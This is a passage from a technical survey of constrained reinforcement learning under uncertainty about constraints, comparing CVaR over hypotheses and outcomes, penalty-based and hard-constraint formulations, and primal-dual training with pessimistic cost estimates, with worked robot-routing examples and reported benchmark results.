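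A more basic difficulty is that few samples fall into a small tail. With 1,000 equally weighted samples and q = 0.01, only 10 determine the CVaR. Suppose a policy has a constraint cost of 100 under a hypothesis with a probability of 0.2%, and zero otherwise. Its true CVaR is 20, because this hypothesis makes up a fifth of the worst 1%. The hypothesis appears twice on average in 1,000 samples, but 14% of the time it doesn't appear at all, which gives an estimate of zero, and 27% of the time it appears exactly once, which gives an estimate of 10. The planner has about a 41% chance of underestimating the CVaR by half or more.

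To have 100 samples in the tail, a planner needs 10,000 samples at q = 0.01 or 2,000 at q = 0.05. It may need more if the samples are not independent. Bayesian constraint inference usually draws them with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces each sample by altering the previous one, so neighbouring samples tend to be similar. If 1,000 such samples are only as informative as 100 independent ones, a 1% tail contains the equivalent of one independent sample. As with sampled chance constraints, comparing many policies on the same samples makes the estimate even less reliable, so the planner should check the finished policy on new samples.

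### Two kinds of tail

Many reinforcement learning papers apply CVaR to a single cost function, averaging the worst random outcomes under it. This protects against bad luck on a trip but not against a wrong belief about the constraint, which the program above handles.

Suppose a robot can use one of two corridors. The first is certainly permitted but wet, and the robot skids on 5% of trips, incurring a cost of 10 each time. The second is dry but has a 5% probability of being forbidden, in which case every trip incurs a cost of 10. The table uses a tail share of 5%.

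| Measure | Wet corridor | Possibly forbidden corridor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected cost | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CVaR over hypotheses | 0.5 | 10 |
| CVaR over outcomes, under the most probable cost function | 10 | 0 |
| CVaR over hypotheses and outcomes together | 10 | 10 |

A robot that limits only CVaR over outcomes would treat the possibly forbidden corridor as completely safe. A robot that limits only CVaR over hypotheses would prefer the wet corridor. In the last row, each combination of a hypothesis and an outcome counts as one case. A stricter option is to compute the CVaR over outcomes under each hypothesis and then take the CVaR of those results over hypotheses. With a 5% tail for both, this can amount to considering only the worst 0.25% of all cases.

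The two tails also require different computations. Visit counts determine a policy's average cost but not how much the cost varies. Ignoring discounting, a robot that spends one step in a costly area on every trip has the same visit counts as one that spends two steps there on every second trip. The first robot incurs the same cost on every trip, while the second incurs twice that cost on half its trips and none on the rest. The linear program assigns both robots the same cost, so it cannot limit the tail of outcomes.

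Sampling outcomes also takes more work than sampling hypotheses, because a planner can reuse old trajectories for a new hypothesis but needs more runs to learn about rare outcomes. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) notes that estimating the gradient of CVaR directly often requires a lot of computation or a great many runs. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) adds that the error of sampled estimates can grow when states have many dimensions. As an alternative, both papers describe training a critic, a neural network that predicts the distribution of future costs or returns, and computing the CVaR from its prediction.

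### Worst-case soft actor-critic

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) used such a critic for constraint costs. Its algorithm, worst-case soft actor-critic, extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that learns from stored experience and encourages some randomness in the policy. Despite its name, the algorithm limits the average cost over the worst share of outcomes, not the cost of the single worst one. The agent observes the costs during training, so all the randomness comes from the environment and the policy, and none from uncertainty about hypotheses.

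In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) compare two critics. The first models the total cost as a normal distribution and predicts its mean and variance. With a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 5 and q = 0.10, the CVaR is 10 + 1.755 × 5, or about 18.8. The second critic predicts any requested quantile of the cost. To estimate the CVaR at q = 0.10, the algorithm averages the predictions at randomly chosen percentiles between the 90th and 100th. With either critic, the algorithm increases the weight on safety when the estimated CVaR exceeds the budget.

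They tested the critics in a toy game about spies, in which taking more risk on a mission brings more information but leaves more traces. When every spy completed 100 missions, total costs were close to normally distributed and both critics kept the CVaR within the budget. In a second version, spies who had gathered too little information after five missions had to retire, which split the costs into two clusters, one for short careers and one for long ones. The normal critic then underestimated the tail and exceeded the budget at small tail shares, while the quantile critic stayed within it at every tail share tested.

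The harder tests used simulated robots that had to reach targets while avoiding hazards. Every unsafe contact cost 1, and the tail share was 0.5. The table gives the average cost of the worst half of 1,000 test runs, together with the average return in the two harder tasks.

| Method | Fixed hazard: tail cost (limit 8) | Point robot: tail cost (limit 25) | Point robot: return | Car: tail cost (limit 25) | Car: return |
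|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAC, no constraint | 19.11 | 71.59 | 28.85 | 247.13 | 21.36 |
| Quantile critic, limit on the mean | 9.61 | 28.74 | 15.46 | 32.34 | 1.40 |
| Normal critic, limit on CVaR | 7.30 | 38.29 | 19.50 | 62.97 | 7.06 |
| Quantile critic, limit on CVaR | 7.18 | 22.60 | 9.23 | 20.13 | 0.64 |

Only the quantile critic with a limit on CVaR met that limit in all three tasks. The point robot's return was 40% lower with this method than with a limit on the mean. The car, which had to press buttons among moving obstacles, got almost no return under either limit.

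With the normal critic, the average cost also exceeded the limit in the two harder tasks, at 37.23 and 58.51, so the failure was not confined to the tail. Yang and colleagues found that the weight on safety soon settled at a low value, as if the policy were already safe. Limiting risk does not keep an agent safe if its critic underestimates the cost. They also note that the method does not ensure safety during training, and they leave epistemic uncertainty about the environment's safety to future work.

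### Uncertainty-aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning

An agent that has inferred its constraint from demonstrations faces both kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) presents Uncertainty-aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning (UAICRL), which deals with both but uses CVaR for only one.

The method alternates between training a policy under the current constraint and improving the constraint by comparing the policy's behaviour with the expert's. A neural network estimates how permissible each action is in each state, and the action's cost is 1 minus that estimate. To handle aleatoric uncertainty, UAICRL trains a critic that predicts 64 quantiles of the total cost and limits the CVaR over outcomes.

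The method measures epistemic uncertainty by how much predictions differ between versions of the constraint network. It creates these versions with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units. The measure is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two versions both give a path a 50% probability of being permitted, the measure is zero because their predictions match. If one gives 0% and the other 100%, the average is still 50%, but the measure is one bit, its largest possible value. More data about such paths could resolve this uncertainty.

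UAICRL tries to reduce this disagreement by generating more training data. It fits one generative model to the expert's trajectories and another to those of the policy in training. It then labels trajectories generated by the first model as permitted and those generated by the second as not permitted, and adds both to the data. The labels are only as reliable as the generative models, since nobody checks whether the expert would have taken the generated paths.

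The versions of the constraint network resemble a sample of constraint hypotheses, and a planner could limit the CVaR of the policy's cost across them. Xu and Liu use them only to train the constraint. If the resulting constraint still permits something forbidden, the CVaR over outcomes does not reflect the error, because the critic predicts costs under that same constraint.

In the first tests, an agent crossed a 7-by-7 grid. At each step, there was a small probability that the environment would replace the agent's action with a random one. The table gives the share of runs that broke the constraint in three layouts.

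| Random actions | Method | Layout 1 | Layout 2 | Layout 3 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | UAICRL | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 1% | Best other method | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 0.1% | UAICRL | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| 0.1% | Best other method | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.52 |

UAICRL had the fewest violations everywhere, but 38% of its runs on the third layout still broke the constraint. Random actions can explain few of these violations, because at a rate of 0.1%, even a 20-step path has only about a 2% chance of containing one. Most must therefore have come from errors in the policy or in the learned constraint, and a CVaR over outcomes does not address errors in the learned constraint.

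The other main tests used five simulated robots with noise in their movements. Most had to stay on one side of a line, although crossing it was the easier way to earn reward. The table includes only the reward a robot collected before its first violation. The best results shown for the other methods may not all come from the same method. All figures are averages and standard deviations over four training runs.

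| Robot | Violation rate, UAICRL | Violation rate, best other | Reward, UAICRL | Reward, best other |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Half-Cheetah | 0.07 ± 0.06 | 0.29 ± 0.16 | 1,714 ± 222 | 615 ± 300 |
| Ant | 0.42 ± 0.17 | 0.29 ± 0.14 | 1,314 ± 533 | 965 ± 432 |
| Walker | 0 | 0 | 400 ± 106 | 222 ± 95 |
| Swimmer | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 0.88 ± 0.03 | 177 ± 31 | 106 ± 29 |
| Pendulum | 0.52 ± 0.20 | 0.87 ± 0.10 | 0.26 ± 0.13 | 0.16 ± 0.13 |

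UAICRL earned the most reward in every task, but its results on constraint violations were mixed. It clearly reduced violations for the Half-Cheetah and the Pendulum. The Ant broke the constraint more often with UAICRL than with three of the four other methods, and the Swimmer broke it in most runs with every method.

The risk settings may explain part of this pattern. Xu and Liu set the risk level to 0.25 for the Half-Cheetah and the Pendulum and to 0.95 for the other three. They define CVaR so that this number is the share of outcomes in the tail. A share of 0.95 leaves out only the best 5% of outcomes, so with nonnegative costs the CVaR can be at most about 5% higher than the average. If the experiments followed that definition, UAICRL was nearly risk-neutral in the three tasks where it did not clearly reduce violations. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot establish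 the cause.

The budget was 0.00000001, which is practically a hard constraint. With a budget this close to zero, limiting CVaR permits nearly the same policies as limiting the average cost. CVaR probably mattered more during training, where it made actions with a small chance of a high cost look worse.

When the researchers gave the agents the true constraint, which removes the uncertainty about it, limiting CVaR led to fewer violations than limiting average cost in most cases, though it sometimes made the agent too cautious to earn much reward. In the grid world, the generated trajectories helped UAICRL avoid forbidding cells without good reason. In the robot tests, versions of UAICRL lacking either the CVaR limit or the generated data still did better than the older methods in most tasks, which suggests both parts help.

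More noise did not always make the results worse. Xu and Liu think the critic has trouble detecting very small noise and therefore underestimates the risk, whereas larger noise visibly widens the predicted distribution of costs. In simulated highway driving with a speed limit of 40 metres per second, their method earned the highest reward with a fairly low violation rate, while the method with the fewest violations drove too cautiously to earn much reward.

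### Recent work, 2025 and 2026

Few methods yet seem to limit the tail of constraint cost over a posterior. Recent work on CVaR in constrained reinforcement learning mostly improves the estimate of random outcomes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) combines a quantile critic for costs with several reward critics trained to differ from one another. It reports the lowest cost in 7 of 10 standard tasks, with reductions of 19% to 63% in tasks that limit a robot's speed. Its critics differ in their reward estimates, while the costs come from a given constraint.

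They also find that adjusting the constraint's penalty weight using CVaR gives a stronger signal of violations than using the average cost. This is relevant to UAICRL, whose published algorithm evaluates actions using CVaR but adjusts the penalty weight using the average cost.

*DIAL* (2025) is closer to the program over hypotheses. It learns a distribution of constraint risk from demonstrations of several tasks, applies CVaR to it, and lets the user change the risk level when the environment changes. But this distribution describes how risk varies across tasks, not uncertainty about what is forbidden in one task. If an action is dangerous in 5% of tasks, knowing the task may remove all of a robot's uncertainty about the action, but it would not resolve a 5% posterior probability that the action is forbidden in that task.

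## How uncertainty about constraints differs from uncertainty about rewards

Most parts of the program that limits the CVaR of constraint costs come from BROIL, which was designed for uncertain rewards. However, treating a belief about constraints as a belief about rewards and using BROIL, or a worst-case reward planner, unchanged can go wrong because a constraint, unlike a reward, has a threshold.

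### An average cost can hide a violation

As noted for Inverse Reward Design, a planner that maximizes expected return can replace an uncertain reward function with its average. It can average uncertain costs in the same way, but the average doesn't show whether a plan stays within its budget. Route C has an average cost of 0.40, so it meets a budget of 0.5 under the average cost function. But its actual cost is zero under three hypotheses and 20 under H4, which is forty times the budget.

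Lowering the budget to zero causes the opposite problem, because it brings back worst-case planning. The robot would wait for the escort even if H4 had a probability of one in a billion.

High and low costs can offset each other across many buildings, but not for a single robot. If a company runs one robot in each of 1,000 buildings and H4 is true in about 20 of them, sending every robot along route C once has a total cost of about 400, or 0.40 per robot.

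### A worst-case plan may not exist

Suppose no escort is available. The highest possible costs of routes A, B and C are 10, 3 and 20. A robot that treats cost as negative reward and plans for the worst case takes B. A robot that must satisfy a hard constraint under every hypothesis has no feasible plan, because H4 forbids all three routes.

With a finite set of policies, one always has the best worst-case return, however bad that return is. The reward planner therefore gives an answer without any sign that it is unacceptable. The constraint planner finds that the problem has no solution and can switch to one of the fallbacks described earlier.

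*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) compares ordinary MDPs with constrained ones. In an ordinary MDP, every policy is acceptable, so the planner doesn't need to check whether an acceptable one exists. With a single constraint, the planner can check this by finding the policy with the lowest expected cost and comparing that cost with the budget. With several constraint hypotheses, the planner has to test all the conditions together, because separate checks can miss conflicts between them. In the earlier example of a corridor with one closed half, each hypothesis allows a safe path, but no path is safe under both. A linear program can test the conditions together if policies may randomize.

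If the policy must be deterministic, the check becomes NP-hard. Szepesvári shows this with a problem equivalent to one in which a robot travels between N towns on one-way roads and earns 1 each time it leaves home, with later rewards discounted. A deterministic policy always takes the same road out of a given town, so the robot can return home every N steps only by visiting each of the other towns exactly once. Checking whether a deterministic policy can earn the total reward for returning every N steps therefore means checking whether such a tour exists, which is known to be NP-hard. Designers may still want deterministic policies, since a self-driving car's decision is difficult to explain or defend if it depended on a random draw.

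### Zero points and units

As the discussion of Inverse Reward Design showed, adding a constant to the returns under one reward hypothesis can change a worst-case planner's choice. For example, suppose one policy has returns of 10 and 0 under two hypotheses, and another has returns of 4 and 5. The planner chooses the second policy because its worst return is higher. If 10 is added to both policies' returns under the second hypothesis, the planner chooses the first policy, even though each hypothesis still ranks the policies the same way.

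*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) restates von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that consistent preferences determine a utility function only up to a positive scale factor and an additive constant. The right constant cannot be inferred from demonstrations, because it never affects what the expert does. Robust reward methods therefore need a reference point, such as the demonstrator's return in BROIL's regret measure or the baseline features that *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* mentions.

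A constraint already has a reference point, its budget. Adding 10 to the cost alone makes the constraint stricter, while adding 10 to both the cost and the budget changes nothing.

The scale of the costs is still uncertain. Yue and colleagues' 2024 paper on exploration describes every cost function that would explain an expert's policy. If the expert avoided an action that would have earned more reward, that action must have a higher expected cost than the expert's behaviour, but the difference can be any positive amount. For a hard constraint, a cost of 1 and a cost of 1,000 explain the expert's choice equally well.

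This does not affect worst-case planning or chance constraints with a budget of zero, because rescaling never turns a zero cost into a positive one. It does affect CVaR, as the comparison of routes B and C showed. For example, doubling all the costs under H3 raises B's CVaR at q = 0.10 from 3.0 to 5.4, above C's 4.0, although each hypothesis still forbids the same routes.

Limiting CVaR therefore requires a common unit for violations under different hypotheses. Such a unit may be hard to find if one hypothesis concerns patients' privacy and another damage to equipment. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar point about rewards, which can represent a set of goals only if all of them can be compared and traded off against each other.

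### Mixing policies

Mixing policies can protect a robot against uncertainty about rewards. With the original returns of (10, 0) and (4, 5), a robot that follows the first policy on one trip in eleven and the second on the rest averages about 4.5 under either hypothesis, compared with the second policy's worst return of 4. No mix of the two policies averages at least 5 under both hypotheses, so a problem with uncertain rewards can also be infeasible if it requires a minimum return.

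As the delivery example showed, mixing does not remove a violation of a hard constraint, and it can make one more likely. If one half of the corridor is closed, and it is equally likely to be the left or the right, a robot that always keeps left has a 50% chance of never breaking the rule, while a robot that alternates between the two halves is certain to break it.

With a soft constraint, however, alternating between the halves can help. Suppose using the closed half has a cost of 2 and the budget is 1. Alternating has an average cost of 1 whichever half is closed, so it satisfies the constraint, whereas always using the same half exceeds the budget if that half is closed. Alternating helps here only because the budget applies to the average over trips. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes such constraints from limits on individual trajectories,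 which can be stricter.

Szepesvári notes that the best policy in a constrained MDP may have to randomize, but in no more states than there are constraints. For example, a robot with a separate expected-cost limit for each of four hypotheses would need to randomize in at most four states.

### The case for treating constraints as penalties

Some researchers question whether constraints need separate treatment at all. If a constraint is just a penalty with the right multiplier, subtracting the penalty from the reward turns each constraint hypothesis into a reward hypothesis. BROIL could then use the whole posterior.

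Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a strong case for learning penalties. Most constraint-inference methods repeatedly adjust a cost function, its weight and a policy. If the set of candidate cost functions includes every positive multiple of each candidate, the weight is redundant, because a cost with a weight of 5 has the same effect as five times that cost with a weight of 1. An ordinary method for inferring rewards can then learn the penalty directly. Hugessen and colleagues report that this simpler approach matches or outperforms earlier methods on a set of simulated control tasks.

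In the delivery example, a penalty works if the robot knows which hypothesis is true. The table shows how large the penalty must be for the fastest permitted route to become the best one.

| True hypothesis | Fastest permitted route | Price needed (minutes per unit of cost) |
|---|---|---:|
| H1 | A | any |
| H2 | B | above 2 |
| H3 | C | above 7.5 |
| H4 | D (wait for an escort) | above 15.3 |

A price of 16 is high enough in every row. But if the robot doesn't know which hypothesis is true and minimizes its expected total, it multiplies the price by the expected cost. The totals are then 22.2 for A, 18.8 for B, 31.4 for C and 60 for D, so it takes B and has a 10% probability of breaking the constraint. It would wait for the escort only at a price above about 153.

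No penalty weight makes this robot choose C, because B is faster and has a lower expected cost. A 5% chance constraint, however, selects C. A fixed fine for any violation, whatever its severity, also makes the robot take C if the fine is between 137.5 and 1,750 minutes. But a fine does not limit the probability of a violation. If H4's probability rose from 2% to 6% and H1's fell by the same amount, a robot with a fine of 200 minutes would still take C, while the 5% limit would make it wait for the escort.

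The right penalty also depends on the task, as in Liu and colleagues' example of two paths to a goal. If waiting for the escort took 90 minutes instead of 60, the penalty needed under H4 would rise to about 25.3, and a robot that kept the old penalty of 16 would take B.

### When no finite price is enough

In continuous problems, even a very large penalty weight may not enforce a hard constraint. Suppose a robot can save x minutes by cutting a distance x into a forbidden field, for a penalty of κx². Its net saving, x − κx², is highest at x = 1/(2κ). Raising κ makes the robot cut in less, but no finite κ keeps it out completely. This may be harmless if x² measures actual damage, but not if any entry is forbidden.

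*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a theorem that the constrained problem and its penalized version have the same optimal value under Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have a cost strictly below the budget. No policy can do this when the budget is zero and costs are never negative, so the theorem does not cover hard constraints. For finite problems, however, linear programming guarantees a suitable finite penalty weight as long as some policy satisfies the constraint. If no policy does, an algorithm that raises the weight after every violation will raise it forever.

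Software often limits the size of a learned penalty too. One version tested by Hugessen and colleagues caps the network's output at a fixed value. They acknowledge that this breaks an assumption of their proof, but expect rescaling the rewards to keep the necessary penalties within range.

Replacing a constraint with a penalty can fail to single out the best policy even when the penalty is exactly right. In an example by Szepesvári, restated here for a robot, a rule requires a one-minute detour on at least half of all trips. The best policy takes the detour on exactly half. The correct penalty is one minute per skipped detour, but every policy then has the same total of travel time and penalties, including one that never takes the detour. If the penalty is slightly higher, the robot always takes the detour, and if it is slightly lower, it never does.

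Hugessen and colleagues claim that a planner that knows the optimal penalty weight can solve the constrained problem exactly. As the example shows, this holds for the optimal value but not necessarily for the policy, because the penalized problem can have several best policies, and some may break the constraint. Methods that also reward randomness, such as maximum entropy methods, avoid such ties but solve a slightly different problem.

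Szepesvári's remedy is to keep adjusting the penalty weight during training, faster than the policy changes. In his simulation, the policy then settled at one half, but it kept swinging between extremes when it changed faster than the weight. He had not seen a complete proof that the remedy works in general.

### Preferences that no single reward can represent

Bowling and colleagues show that constraints can produce preferences that no reward function could. Suppose a robot's average cost per trip must not exceed 1, and it has three routes: a fast one that takes 10 minutes and has a cost of 2, a medium one that takes 20 minutes and has a cost of 1, and a safe one that takes 40 minutes and has no cost. The robot prefers the medium route because the fast one exceeds the limit. Now suppose it must take the safe route on half of its trips. If it takes the fast route on the other half, it averages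 25 minutes and a cost of 1, which is within the limit. The medium route would give an average of 30 minutes and a cost of 0.5, so the robot now prefers the fast route.

A robot that maximizes a single expected reward cannot change its preference in this way, because the safe trips contribute the same amount to both options. The reversal violates the independence axiom, one of the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Someone who accepts the axiom may conclude that limits on average cost are at fault rather than rewards.

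A hard constraint violates the continuity axiom, though it does not cause this reversal. If a robot has two permitted routes, one better than the other, the axiom requires some random choice between the better route and a forbidden one to be exactly as good as the worse permitted route. Under a hard constraint, any chance of taking the forbidden route makes that random choice unacceptable. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider hard constraints a more natural way than penalties to express a rule such as not hitting pedestrians. Their view is most convincing for violations that a car can avoid with certainty.

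*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a broader class of problems that includes constrained MDPs. It shows that for some problems in this class, no fixed reward function of the current state and action can express the goal.

### Learned penalties in new environments

Yue and colleagues (2025) compare learning a penalty with learning a separate cost function. If other quantities are equal, their upper bound on the number of samples needed to learn the penalty is (1 − γ)² times the bound for the cost function, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.9, the bound for the cost function is a hundred times as large. These are upper bounds, so the actual difference may be smaller.

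A separate cost function has an advantage over a penalty when the robot moves to a new environment. Yue and colleagues prove that different rewards or dynamics there can cancel out a learned penalty, as happened when the escort took longer. A learned cost function still keeps the robot safe in the critical regions that the two environments share, though not necessarily elsewhere. This doesn't contradict the good results of Hugessen and colleagues, because a penalty can be large enough for the task where the robot learned it but too small for another.

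A planner with a posterior over penalties would have to adjust the penalty separately for each hypothesis whenever the task changed. It could not do this from the penalties alone, because a large penalty may reflect either a severe violation or a shortcut that would have earned much more reward in the original task.

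## Pessimistic cost estimates in primal-dual training, from 2020

The right penalty for breaking a constraint depends on the task, so a designer rarely knows it in advance. Primal-dual training adjusts the penalty while the agent learns. The primal part improves the policy under the current penalty on constraint cost, called the multiplier, and the dual part then updates the multiplier. This works for problems too large for a linear program, but it relies on an estimate of the policy's cost that may be wrong. Work since 2020 has therefore added a margin to the estimate that grows with its uncertainty.

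### The primal-dual loop

Each round of training has four steps:

1. Estimate the current policy's constraint cost and the standard deviation (SD) of that estimate.
2. Add a margin to get the pessimistic estimate Ĉ = mean + k × SD.
3. Improve the policy so that it scores higher on reward − λĈ, where λ is the multiplier.
4. Replace λ with λ + η(Ĉ − d), or with zero if the result is negative. Here d is the budget and η is a step size.

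The last step raises the Lagrange multiplier while the cost estimate exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise. In the delivery example, the standard deviation measures how much a route's cost varies across the four hypotheses. Route A's average cost is 0.76 and its average squared cost is 3.12, so its standard deviation is √(3.12 − 0.76²), or about 1.59.

| Route | Minutes | Estimate at k = 0 | SD | Estimate at k = 1 | Estimate at k = 2 |
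|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10 | 0.76 | 1.59 | 2.35 | 3.95 |
| B | 14 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 2.10 |
| C | 25 | 0.40 | 2.80 | 3.20 | 6.00 |
| D (wait for an escort) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a budget of 1.5, every route is admissible at k = 0, so the robot takes A. At k = 1 only B and D remain, and it takes B. At k = 2 it has to wait for the escort.

The loop keeps switching between A and B. Suppose k = 1, η = 1 and λ starts at zero. The robot takes A, which is 0.85 over the budget, so λ rises by 0.85 per round. After five rounds λ is 4.25, and B's lower penalty outweighs its four extra minutes. But B is 0.30 under the budget, so λ falls by 0.30 per round, and three rounds later the robot takes A again. The switching continues because λ moves around 3.5, the approximate value at which the two routes are equally good. The estimates meet the budget on average over many rounds, but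 exceed it in the rounds with A.

The margin is also only a rough guide to the probability of exceeding the budget. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability that a cost is at least k standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + k²), which is 50% for k = 1 and 20% for k = 2. Guaranteeing a probability of at most 5% for any distribution requires a k of about 4.4, whereas 1.645 is enough for a normal distribution. The margin can be too strict as well. If a route costs 0 or 1.5 with equal probability, its estimate at k = 2 is 2.25, although it never exceeds the budget of 1.5. A limit on CVaR over the posterior would accept this route, because CVaR cannot exceed the worst possible cost.

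### Why optimization finds underestimated costs

Even if an agent's cost estimates are correct on average, the estimate for the policy it chooses tends to be too low. Suppose two routes both have a true cost of 2, and each estimate is independently 1 or 3 with equal probability. An agent that picks the route with the lower estimate gets a 1 three-quarters of the time, so the estimate for its chosen route averages 1.5. With ten such routes, the lowest estimate is almost always 1.

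In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain how this error grows during training. Agents usually estimate an action's long-run cost by adding its immediate cost to their own estimate of later costs, so an estimate that is too low also lowers the estimates for earlier actions. The problem is worse in off-policy learning, which reuses data from older policies, because the current policy may favour actions that are rare in that data. When Wu and colleagues trained soft actor-critic with a multiplier and no margin, it severely underestimated costs and often broke the constraint.

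Errors in cost estimates also do more damage than errors in reward estimates. An agent can choose the right action with inaccurate reward estimates as long as they rank the actions correctly. But the multiplier rises or falls depending on whether the estimated cost is above or below the budget. If a policy's true cost is 26 and the budget is 25, an estimate of 24 lowers the multiplier when it should rise.

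### Guarantees for small problems

Theoretical work on these methods studies agents that start without knowing the costs, the rewards or the dynamics, and learn them over K attempts at a task, called episodes. The measure of success is regret, the total reward lost compared with the best safe policy. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) analysed several algorithms in which both the regret and the total constraint violation grow at most in proportion to √K, apart from logarithmic factors. The average violation per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, but the total can keep growing.

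Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, removed this growth with two algorithms. The first, OptPess-LP, requires a policy already known to be safe, with a cost strictly below the budget. It estimates the cost of each action from past visits and adds a margin:

pessimistic cost = average observed cost + (1 + H|S|) β, with β = √(Z/N)

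Here H is the number of steps in an episode, |S| the number of states, N the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state at that step, and Z a logarithmic term that depends on the required confidence. One β covers errors in the cost. The other H|S| cover errors in the dynamics, since each of the |S| transition probabilities may be wrong by β and each such error can affect the cost of all remaining steps.

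The agent follows the known safe policy until that policy's estimated cost, including the margin, is well below the budget. It then uses a linear program to choose among all policies whose pessimistic cost is within the budget. It adds a bonus to the reward of rarely tried actions to encourage exploration. With probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ, no policy it uses has an expected cost above the budget, and the regret still grows only with √K. Individual episodes can exceed the budget by chance.

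The margin is very large in practice. Suppose the maximum cost per step is 1. For a grid of 25 cells with eight moves per cell, 20 steps per episode, a billion episodes and 95% confidence, an action needs roughly 950 million visits before its margin falls to 0.1.

The second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, requires that a safe policy exists and that its cost is known, but the policy itself can be unknown. It reverses the usual arrangement by subtracting the uncertainty from the cost estimates, which encourages exploration, and adding a separate margin when it updates the multiplier. With this margin, which shrinks as training proceeds, the total violation stays below a constant regardless of the number of episodes. But this total lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones. An agent that exceeds its budget by 1 in each of 100 episodes and stays 1 below it in each of another 100 has a total violation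 of zero.

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, implemented OptPess-LP and found it so cautious that it kept using its safe starting policy for long periods. Their own algorithm, also called DOPE, handles the same unknowns and also uses a linear program, a pessimistic cost and a reward bonus. It adds a further source of optimism by planning with the most favourable dynamics consistent with the data. It remains safe because the margin on the cost is large enough to cover the difference between the favourable dynamics and the true ones.

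DOPE satisfies the constraint in every episode with probability at least 1 − 5δ, and its regret bound is lower than OptPess-LP's by a factor of √|S|, which is five for a grid of 25 cells. It also begins by running a safe policy, and this phase depends on the gap between that policy's cost and the budget. Halving the gap quadruples the bound on the number of starting episodes.

Bura and colleagues compared the algorithms in small simulations, averaging over 20 runs. In one, a device streaming media through a base station had to avoid running out of data, but could use the fast service in at most half of the steps on average. DOPE and OptPess-LP never broke this constraint, but only DOPE got past the phase in which regret grows steadily. An algorithm without a margin learned fastest but broke the constraint by a substantial amount.

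### Margins from disagreement between networks

A robot with continuous sensor readings may never be in exactly the same state twice, so counting visits does not work. Wu and colleagues instead train several neural networks to predict the long-run cost, using the same data but different random initial weights. The networks' predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce. The pessimistic estimate is the average of the predictions plus k times their standard deviation.

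To reduce the swings in the multiplier, their method, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), adds a penalty on the squared distance from the budget. In effect, this replaces λ with

λ + c(Ĉ − d), or zero if that is negative

where c controls the strength of the correction. With λ = 2 and c = 10, a policy that is 0.1 over the budget immediately faces a price of 3, and one that is 0.1 under it a price of 1. The ordinary loop would need several rounds to make such a change. As the policy settles down, it collects more data on similar behaviour, the networks agree more closely, and the margin shrinks.

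In tests with simulated robots, the method needed less data than the other off-policy methods, including worst-case soft actor-critic, and violated the constraints less during training. Without a margin (k = 0), violations rose significantly, and in two tasks the agent never learned to satisfy the constraint. A large k reduced the reward. Without the squared penalty, performance fluctuated widely, but making the penalty too strong slowed learning.

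Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on an advertising platform, with 204.8 million bids from 47,244 advertisers over four weeks. The policy had to maximize total payments while giving each advertiser its target return, and the researchers could update it only once a week. In the fourth week, total payments under CAL were 226 on a normalized scale, compared with 96 for the best other method, and CAL's violation rate was 17.3%, compared with at least 19.5% for the other methods. The margin helped but did not guarantee that the policy met the constraints.

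Such margins can fail when the networks all make similar errors. In a task where costs were rare, the pessimistic estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from so few costs. If none of the networks has been trained on a violation, they may all predict a low cost, which would make the margin small.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) uses a memory of earlier experience to add an extra cost that steers the agent away from regions where costs were high. For agents that learn only from a fixed dataset, *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the estimated cost of unsafe actions and of actions outside the data. According to *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), off-policy methods still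 lack a principled way to explore within a cost limit while keeping their estimates conservative.

### Observed costs and inferred costs

In CAL, the uncertainty is about a policy's long-run cost, which depends on both the costs and the dynamics. But like OptPess and DOPE, CAL observes the cost of each action after taking it. A robot with an inferred constraint usually gets no such feedback, and could take route A a thousand times without learning whether H2 is true, unless someone complained. The robot's margin should therefore stay the same until it receives new evidence about the constraint, rather than shrinking with experience as it does in CAL.

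The same loop can use a posterior over constraints if each network predicts the long-run cost under a different hypothesis. If the networks all learn from one inferred cost function, their disagreement will not reveal an error in that function. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) takes the simpler approach of using a single cost estimate with no margin. Its agent reads a constraint written in ordinary language, predicts the cost of its actions and trains with a multiplier, without ever observing the true cost.

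### Safe RLHF and its learned cost model

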